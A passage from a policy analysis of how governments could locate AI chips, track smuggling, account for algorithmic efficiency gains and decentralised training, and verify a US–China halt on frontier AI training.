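Knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to locate it, because American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. Barnett, citing research by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, says that most AI chips are in US data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. The figures for China are the least reliable. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their count of Chinese clusters as a lower bound because little information about them is public.

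Many more of the AI chips already sold have been traced to an owner than to a location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's data to estimate how many could be found. Koopmanschap and Barten both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, and Koopmanschap also helped to design the "Compute Pause Button". They report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company, but only 15 per cent of the total to a particular site. Epoch looked only for very large data centres and had to rely on public sources, so a government with legal powers could do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace the owners of many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million with no known owner.

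### How much could the missing chips train?

At the sustained speed used earlier, the amount of computation that one H100 performs in a year is:

10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

A thousand H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Forty thousand would perform about 5 × 10^26, close to the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025.

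If an inventory of 10 million chips is 99 per cent complete, 100,000 chips are missing. In a year, those chips could perform two and a half times the computation used in that record training run. With a stock of 20 million, officials would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent of the chips to leave fewer than 40,000 missing.

Missing chips are much less dangerous if nobody can pool them. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so 100,000 chips spread across thousands of unconnected businesses could not train a frontier model. Somebody would have to collect them, supply the power and fast cabling, and hire engineers to run them. A government or a large company could do this, but a university department with 50 chips could not.

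Scher and Thiergart warn in a 2024 MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. Better methods of training over ordinary networks would make this easier. After somebody has trained a dangerous model, a single server may be enough to run it.

How complete the inventory has to be depends on what the halt forbids. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 hidden chips could reach that limit in about a month, and 100 could reach it in about ten months. To enforce this limit, inspectors would have to find clusters small enough to fit in a shipping container.

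### Following the sales records

The search would naturally start with the companies that sold the chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Writing to those customers would therefore cover a large part of Nvidia's sales, and Google could report its own chips.

Officials would have much better information than outside researchers have now, because manufacturers know how many chips they shipped and a government could demand the exact figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on financial reports, analysts and the press, and for most kinds of chip its high estimate is about twice its low one. That range is too wide to show whether 1 per cent of the chips were missing.

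However, a chip maker's sales records often don't show who ended up with the chips. Nvidia may deliver chips to a server maker, which sells the servers to a distributor, which sells them to the final owner. Scher and colleagues therefore propose also collecting records for the previous few years from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Even classified government projects probably bought their chips from one of these suppliers.

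Cloud companies would have to report who was using their chips, because a Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia without appearing in a sales record. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without a "know your customer" scheme or something like it, which would require cloud companies to check who their customers are. A rule that took effect only after a halt would identify current customers, but a cloud company might never have collected reliable information about who rented its chips the year before.

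### The chips that smugglers moved

Sales records are least useful when a buyer lied to the seller. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there anyway.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Epoch calculated it in two ways. One starts from the almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents described in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each seems to sell.

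Other estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS (2025)). An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The overlap among all these ranges is only weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk's figure builds on the one from CNAS and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

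The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central assumption is that investigators have detected about a quarter of it, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Officials taking an inventory would face the same problem, because they would have to guess how many chips were missing from records that smugglers had falsified.

Epoch discusses two cases that show how far sales records can help. American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary that sent servers on to China. If the accusation is true, investigators could use the sales records to trace the chips only as far as the intermediary. In the second case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Officials could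 find such gaps by comparing a company's purchases with a physical count. The gap does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and Epoch acknowledges that possibly none of those chips went to China.

Customs data can reveal smuggling that is missing from company records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap suggests that more than $3 billion worth of chips went through Malaysia illegally, but it doesn't show which buildings they are in now.

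Procurement records, by contrast, name buyers but cover very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions had bought between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts. That is far fewer than Epoch's 660,000, and a secret laboratory would be unlikely to disclose its purchases.

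The Chinese government may be able to find smuggled chips more easily than the US government can. Selling them is not illegal inside China, so their owners have less reason to hide them from the Chinese government. If China wanted a halt, it could order owners to declare their chips and would probably find many of them, though the United States would still have to decide whether to believe what China reported.

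### Looking for the buildings

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need building permits, substations, transmission lines and large cooling plants. An earlier Epoch count of 15 million H100-equivalents implied a power demand of more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

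Smaller sites are much less conspicuous. The table combines the physical signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe with the schedule that Scher and colleagues propose for bringing clusters under monitoring. The third column uses the calculation above.

| H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in a year | What an outsider might notice | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.3 × 10^27 | Substation, power lines, huge cooling plant | Day 1 |
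| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.3 × 10^26 | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.3 × 10^25 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.3 × 10^24 | Nothing distinctive | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 × 10^23 | Nothing distinctive | Year 2 |

Satellite images can help find clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but needs cooling equipment normally found only on much larger buildings. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than a program based on public images. But better images would not help much in finding a 100-chip cluster, which can fit inside a 12-metre container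 with ordinary air-conditioning.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all of those, even if the number has grown a lot since then. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity. Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and aluminium smelters also draw a lot of power around the clock, so an owner could use one to disguise a data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre.

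These size limits assume that the owner is not trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Hiding 100,000 would be difficult, but a state could disguise the cooling, draw power from an existing factory, or divide the chips among ten sites.

### Inspections and amnesties

Inspectors can settle most doubts about a suspicious building by going inside, because racks of AI servers do not look like anything else. They can also count the chips and leave cameras to check that none are moved. But they have to know which building to visit, and a warning gives the owner time to prepare. Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025, in his *Written Testimony*, that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had deceived the inspectors about which servers they held. Unannounced visits would make such deception harder,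 though many governments would resist them at military sites.

For small clusters, paying owners to come forward may be more effective. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy the chips, or let owners keep them if they move them to monitored data centres, perhaps with cheap electricity as an incentive. Governments would also buy broken chips so that nobody could repair them and use them elsewhere. An amnesty would help with smuggled chips, whose owners might otherwise fear prosecution.

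Buying back chips under an amnesty could be quite cheap. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would have cost about $3 billion. The most likely sellers are start-ups, universities and small cloud companies that can no longer use their chips as they intended. Some would keep their chips if they expected the halt to end soon. A state with a secret AI project would not sell at any price, so an amnesty would mainly reduce the number of places where inspectors had to look for such a project.

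Secret projects also employ people who might talk. Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers and would interview technicians, builders and equipment suppliers. They argue that a worldwide halt would happen only if many people were worried about AI, so whistleblowers would probably come forward. That is plausible in an open society, but less so at a military laboratory whose staff believe the other side is cheating.

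### Could chips report where they are?

A chip that can prove its location would save inspectors a lot of work. Scher and Thiergart describe a method based on timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a private key (a secret number stored on the chip), and the server measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 kilometres apart, so a signal needs at least 26 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen. The owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. Replies to several servers narrow the location further, though they may reveal only the general area rather than the building.

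Location checks fail if someone extracts the chip's private key. A smuggler could then put a small device near the Singapore server to answer in the chip's place, while the chip was in Shenzhen. The checks therefore need chips that resist tampering, and today's chips might not resist a well-resourced state.

Location checks are more useful for new chips than old ones. Manufacturers could build a well-protected key into each new chip, but existing chips would need a firmware update, which their owners could refuse to install. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling this update with important security updates, but somebody running a secret cluster would probably do without those. Scher and Thiergart also mention fitting a second processor beside an existing chip, but that would not help find the chip, since anyone able to fit the processor would already know where the chip was.

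A missing reply is not much help either. Officials would know that something may be wrong with a particular chip, but they would still have to look for it to find out whether it was hidden, switched off, broken or in a warehouse.

American lawmakers have proposed making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have made the Commerce Department require them on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have had to report chips found in the wrong place. The United States has also put pressure on other governments. It asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025), and Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules.

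These measures are designed to stop smuggling, so they apply to exports. They would help locate some of the chips that are hardest to find, but they would not register the chips inside the United States, where most of the world's stock is. China would want to know about those chips before it agreed to a halt.

### Are new chips easier to track than old ones?

Barnett thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold. The supply chain supports this view, since TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Officials could record each chip as it left the factory, but finding it two years later might mean tracing it through several resellers.

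His comparison has two weaknesses. First, many of the smuggled chips were new. Epoch estimates that roughly half of the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were Nvidia's Blackwell models, its newest at the time. It was known where those chips were made, and the smuggling happened after they were sold. Second, a register of new chips would have to track each one to its data centre and keep checking that it was still there, which is much more work than watching a few factories.

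Western records also don't cover chips made in China. Epoch estimates that Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, judging by the chips' rated speeds. The United States could not register new Huawei chips without the Chinese government's help, and they will be a growing share of the chips it would need to know about.

But not all old chips are hard to find. The five largest American owners have no obvious way to hide millions of chips, and could list them from their own records. So Barnett is right about chips that have passed through resellers, small buyers and smugglers, but a government could wait to locate the chips held by hyperscalers (the largest data-centre operators) without losing much.

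### How long would a late inventory take?

The draft treaty's schedule looks fast because it depends on a lot of preparation. Before day 1, governments would be watching clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and they would have built secure sites for relocated chips and trained the staff. Even with this preparation, Scher and colleagues expect it to take two years to reach the smallest clusters covered by the treaty.

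A government starting from nothing would be slower. It could probably get lists from the largest owners within a few weeks, since it would know whom to ask and they would have the records. Other large companies would probably need about 90 days, which is what the American reporting order of 2023 allowed for the first reports. Clusters of around 1,000 chips might take several more months to find, because investigators would have to trace sales through distributors and visit buildings. Finding smaller clusters would probably take more than two years.

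The count might be about 95 per cent complete if Koopmanschap and Barten are right that roughly a million of the 20 million H100-equivalents would have no known owner. Some of those chips would be broken or scattered, but counting alone could rule out a secret frontier training run only if it covered 99.8 per cent of chips. Governments would have to rely on the difficulty of pooling the missing chips unnoticed, which is considerable for a company but much less so for a major state.

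Announcing a halt would also make the search harder. It would give owners a reason to hide expensive equipment that officials might confiscate, and a server is small enough to move in a van. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. A register started in ordinary times would avoid much of this by recording where chips were before their owners had a reason to hide them.

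If the stock of chips keeps growing tenfold every two years, a register of new sales would also cover about two-thirds of it after one year and 90 per cent after two. The register could therefore be useful even if it left out older chips at first. It would not reduce the number of older chips already missing. Those would gradually wear out, but in the meantime better algorithms would let their owners do more with each one.

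Governments can wait to ask Google or Microsoft for a list of their chips, but they have much more reason to start recording sales to resellers and small buyers now. Once those chips have changed hands a few times, there may be no reliable record to follow.

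## How do better algorithms and decentralised training weaken a compute-based switch?

A compute-based off switch gets weaker over time, even if no one uses it. Each year developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability, so clusters that are too small to matter now could matter within a few years, and inspectors might be unable to find them. New methods also let people pool small clusters over ordinary internet connections. Governments could slow both trends by restricting AI research, but such restrictions are part of a pause.

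### How fast is the compute requirement falling?

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability achieved with a given amount of compute, rises when researchers improve network designs, training methods or data. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) calculates from comparisons like this that the compute needed for a given score has fallen by a factor of two to five each year.

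The standard estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates. Dario Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues inferred a threefold fall from declining prices, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Aaron Scher's estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is far higher, at 16- to 60-fold.

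These studies measured different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, in models from 2012 to 2023. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training, where developers have recently made large gains. He also measured how quickly others match a capability once one developer has reached it. Catching up is easier than going first, because followers know that the goal is possible and can train their models on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities using about 3 per cent of its training compute.

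Efficiency at the frontier, by contrast, is the gain in the best achievable capability that better methods would bring with the same amount of compute. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers train families of small models and extrapolate.

For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median line showed a 16-fold fall a year, and a weighted average showed about 60-fold. But some lines were based on only two or three models, and the individual slopes ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year.

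Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. He also suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew his objection about those models. Shah still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. But he agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up progress. In the comments on Scher's post, he predicted that the compute needed to reach one capability level would fall roughly 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

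Scher and Ho are both uncertain about their estimates. Scher expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess was tenfold, with a range from 2 to 50. A government planning an off switch could reasonably use tenfold as its central figure, but it would be unwise to depend on it.

### How long would a small cluster take to catch up?

Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so it falls short by a factor of about 40. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the gap closes after t years, where:

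r^t = 40, so t = ln 40 / ln r

The table gives the result for this cluster and for three other sizes.

| Hidden H100s | Shortfall today | Years to close at 3× a year | At 10× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4× | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 40× | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 400× | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 2,500× | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The owner would then need up to a year to carry out the training run.

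The calculation assumes that the cluster runs all year without anyone noticing, and that its owner has the best methods. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a hidden project might be a year or more behind. It would need compute for experiments as well as for the final run.

The 60-fold column is probably too pessimistic for a halt that comes before anyone has trained a dangerous model. It describes how fast developers can match capabilities that others have already reached, but a secret project during such a halt would have no more advanced model to learn from. The slower rates are therefore a better guide. If the halt came later, the faster rates would apply, but theft of the dangerous model's weights would then be a more urgent problem than training.

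Small clusters may also miss some of the gains. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements grow with scale like this, part of the measured progress comes from companies building bigger clusters, and a cluster that stays small would not get it. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers extrapolated from tiny runs to ones about 100,000 times larger.

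Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and this matters as much as how fast algorithms improve. If it would take 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the 1,000-chip cluster could train one after 7.5 years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or after 3.6 years if they become ten times as efficient. If such a model is only slightly beyond what companies have already trained, small clusters could train one outside the switch's control much sooner.

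### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of computation, or an equivalent measure such as cluster size, at which a policy stops working. A ban on huge training runs may be enforceable when a ban on small ones is not, but better algorithms reduce the computation that dangerous runs need, bringing them closer to the size at which a ban can't be enforced.

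Enforcement involves three jobs: preventing banned uses of monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden clusters. Policing monitored chips gets more expensive as smaller clusters become dangerous, but it remains possible because inspectors already know where the chips are and can cut their power. Controlling where new chips go depends on the few factories that make them. Somebody might eventually build a secret chip factory, but it would be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied. Finding hidden clusters fails first, because clusters below about 10,000 H100-equivalents start to look like ordinary buildings.

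A cluster of 10,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which limit training compute, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Breaking the highest limit within a year would take about 77,000 hidden H100s, which inspectors would have a fair chance of finding. Breaking a limit of 10^25 FLOP would take fewer than 800, so inspectors would have to rely on informants and sales records. Governments could choose the higher limit because it is easier to enforce, but better algorithms would soon make it too lenient. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after about 22 months a cluster of 10,000 H100s could train in a year a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would take about 11 months to reach that point.

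Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single study. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could defeat a policy before the technical limits do. The idea is useful even if the number is wrong, because it gives governments something to measure. Each year, governments could hide test clusters of different sizes and send inspectors to look for them.

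### Training across many small sites

Large AI companies already train across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Kryś, Sharma and Egan, who wrote the paper, distinguish this from decentralised training, in which many small sites cooperate over the internet. Companies use several data centres mainly because a single site may not get enough electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. None of this weakens an off switch much, since each of those sites would be enormous.

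Decentralised training could do more harm to the switch, although ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the usual method. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every batch, the groups exchange gradients, which list the adjustment each parameter needs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through this for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training it this way would take about 5,000 years.

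In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps and then sends only the total change to the model. This reduces traffic between sites about 500-fold with a small loss of quality. Later versions round the numbers to 4 bits instead of 32, send only the largest changes, or transmit one part of the model while still training another. Other methods split the model itself between sites, so that no site needs enough memory to hold all of it.

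Decentralised training loses some efficiency. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site. If better algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold each year, they would make up for that loss in about nine months.

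The largest decentralised training runs over the internet that Epoch AI had found by December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest frontier runs. Covenant AI was then training a model with 72 billion parameters. The largest active network had about a three-hundredth of the computing speed of a frontier data centre. The compute used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips.

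These open projects are a poor guide to what a secret one could do. They recruit participants in public, so a government could find them and order them to stop. A state or a rich company could instead buy many small clusters and link them privately. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates this kind of evasion using results from published experiments, and finds that somebody could exceed 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, divided into sites too small to require monitoring. A major state could afford that, but it would have to buy the equivalent of roughly 130,000 H100s, at 2025 prices, without leaving a trail. The simulation also extrapolates to scales nobody has tried.

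### Can rules keep small clusters from joining up?

MIRI changed its draft treaty because of Rahman's work. The original version required governments to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It counted chips in different places as one cluster if the links between them exceeded 25 gigabits a second, or if the chips worked together on the same task. An evader could keep the links below that speed, and if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster. The threshold is also high, at about 400 times the speed of the household connection in Epoch AI's example. At 25 gigabits a second, the eight-day exchange would take about half an hour.

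The new version also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because each site needs memory to hold its copy of the model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) claims that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier run and requires five times as many sites. The evader would then need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might reveal the operation.

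MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. This is convincing if the evader is a company, but less so if it is a state that can put the equipment in military bases and use its own soldiers as technicians. MIRI's argument also assumes that governments have already found and registered a very large percentage of the existing chips. Otherwise, they couldn't enforce the memory limit on clusters they didn't know about.

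Barnett suggests that governments could also lower the size threshold for monitoring, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or tell intelligence agencies to search for secret networks. Lowering the threshold would be the most direct response, but it would bring more ordinary businesses and universities under monitoring. Internet providers would have trouble recognising a project that exchanged data only occasionally and disguised it.

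Limits on connection speed might also help inside monitored data centres, by allowing chips to be used to answer users' questions while making it hard to train a model across many of them. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* treats DiLoCo as a test case for such limits, because this method greatly reduces the communication that training needs. A limit that stops ordinary training today might not stop newer methods, so governments would have to keep revising it.

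### When inference becomes the problem

An off switch works best if training is the dangerous step, because training takes many chips. Reasoning models weaken this assumption, since they perform better when they work longer on a problem. A developer could obey a limit on training and still get dangerous results by using more compute on each answer. Barnett notes that this might be manageable if dangerous results took so much inference that only large, monitored clusters could provide it. It would be much harder if a small cluster could produce them by running for a month.

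Newer training methods also make training look more like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. Producing the attempts is inference. It takes most of the computation and can be divided among separate sites. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model, and producing the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them. During a halt, a monitored data centre could appear to be serving customers while it generated attempts for a secret training run elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputing a data centre's outputs to check that nobody has hidden such attempts in them.

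A model that can do AI research creates a worse problem. Training it might take a hundred thousand chips, but afterwards a small cluster could run it to search for more efficient algorithms. Each improvement would reduce the compute needed to train the next dangerous model, and inspectors would have no large training run to detect. Restrictions on human researchers would do little to stop this. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before companies build such a system, not just before they build one that can directly cause a catastrophe.

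Barnett points out that AI companies are already racing to automate their research. If they even partly succeed, algorithmic progress over the next few years may be faster than historical rates suggest.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but think a long halt would fail without it. They give three reasons. Compute requirements fall steadily, so consumer computers would eventually be enough to develop dangerous AI. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, such as the transformer, which alone cut compute requirements about 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. And researchers might find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods.

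The proposed treaty would restrict research that makes AI more generally capable or helps people evade monitoring, such as work on better decentralised training. Research on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. Smaller training runs would have to use approved methods, so that inspectors could recognise a new algorithm as evidence of forbidden work.

Verification would depend mainly on people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills for this work, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Scher's paper on research restrictions examines more than 20 options, including international search warrants and software that reviews training code and alerts a human only if it finds something suspicious. MIRI singles out whistleblower protection as easy to introduce and requiring no new technology. But a state that refuses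 to open its military data centres would probably also refuse to open its classified research programmes.

Research restrictions are difficult for supporters of the middle position because, unlike legal authority, they can't be left unused until they are needed. A ban on efficiency research preserves the switch only if it is already in force, so it moves part of the cost of use into the standing cost. Companies would also object strongly, because the methods that help a secret project also make their own models cheaper to train. Even a narrow ban on decentralised training research would affect Google DeepMind and Meta, which work on it partly to reuse old hardware and cope with failures.

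Governments can keep a switch without restricting research, but it will weaken. They could partly compensate by monitoring smaller clusters each year. If monitoring starts at 1,000 chips and compute requirements fall tenfold a year, the monitoring threshold would have to drop to 100 chips after one year and 10 after two. If requirements fall threefold a year, the threshold would still be above 100 chips after two years. Governments could probably keep up with the slower rate for a while, but not with the faster one.

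Larger clusters benefit from better methods too, perhaps more than small ones do. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the transformer's advantage at 10- to 50-fold at large scale and supports the idea that some advances help only at that scale. The first dangerous model will therefore probably come from a large company with a huge cluster, which an off switch can reach. This is a good reason to think a weakened switch would still be worth having. It is less reassuring once a halt begins, because the large clusters stop training while the hidden ones continue, and a secret project can be dangerous without overtaking anyone.

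A halt might slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research, because researchers test new ideas by training models, and many of those experiments need large clusters. Ho makes a similar point about AI systems that automate research, which may not improve quickly without more compute. If he is right, the compute requirement would fall more slowly during a halt than in the years before it, and an off switch would weaken mostly before it was used.

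Barnett accepts that a short halt may not need limits on research. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 1.7 in six months, and if it falls tenfold a year, by a factor of 3.2. Governments could allow for that by setting a lower threshold at the start. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that got round its proposed restrictions on monitored data centres, and governments could use that year to build better verification. But the guess assumes that AI isn't already speeding up the research. If a government waited until AI had automated much of AI research, even a short halt might need limits on what the existing models could do.

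## Could rival states verify a halt they had not prepared for?

The United States and China could probably verify a crude halt within months of deciding on one, if each let the other's inspectors in. A crude halt means switching AI chips off, destroying some of them or ceasing to make more. The two countries could not yet verify a selective halt, which would stop large training runs but leave existing models working, because most of the tools for checking what a chip is doing would take years to finish. A government that prepares less would therefore have to rely on a cruder and more expensive halt.

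### What each side would have to check

A lasting halt needs both the United States and China, because if only one paused, the other could overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing to stop developers elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates date from November 2025, and the strength of Moonshot AI's latest model suggests that six months may now be too long.

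Neither government would take the other's word that it had stopped. Each would want to know whether all the chips in the other's declared data centres were still there, whether undeclared data centres existed, and what any chips still running were doing. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre fairly easily. Finding undeclared data centres is much harder, whatever kind of halt is in place. What the chips are running matters only if the halt allows some of them to run.

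### Telling training from inference

In a selective halt, a data centre with 100,000 chips could still lawfully answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to establish that it wasn't also training a forbidden model, but they couldn't read the customers' data, the company's code or the model's weights, since an inspector with access to the weights could copy the model.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre logs everything its chips do, and inspectors check the log. The owner then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

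A stricter compute limit gives more protection against dangerous models but is much harder to verify. An H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a month, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them to rule out one such run. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would use nearly the whole month's capacity, so inspectors would have to account for only about 4 per cent. Spreading the run over a year would raise the two figures to 99.9 and 92 per cent.

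Inspectors could test the log by re-running a random sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. If one entry in a hundred were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. This would need only modest computing power, but finding somewhere to do it is harder. Both governments would have to trust that the data centre leaked nothing and that the other had not tampered with it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

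The table gives their main methods, with the readiness they estimated in November 2024.

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors count chips and leave cameras | Getting into secret sites | At once |
| Bandwidth limits | Connections between groups of chips carry enough data for answers but too little for training | Training methods that communicate less | Soon, with minor changes to existing equipment |
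| Re-running declared work | Inspectors repeat a sample of jobs | A data centre that both sides trust | Needs an early start |
| Secure processor beside each chip | It records the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can reach | Surviving attack by a state | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to fit it |
| Power readings | Analysts infer the type of work from electricity use | Owners can disguise the work | Uncertain; easier with temporary access to code |
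| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Frightened or loyal staff may say nothing | At once |

If governments had paid for the secure processor in November 2024, a tested version might exist by now. But in 2026, Barnett was still asking for such tools to move past prototypes.

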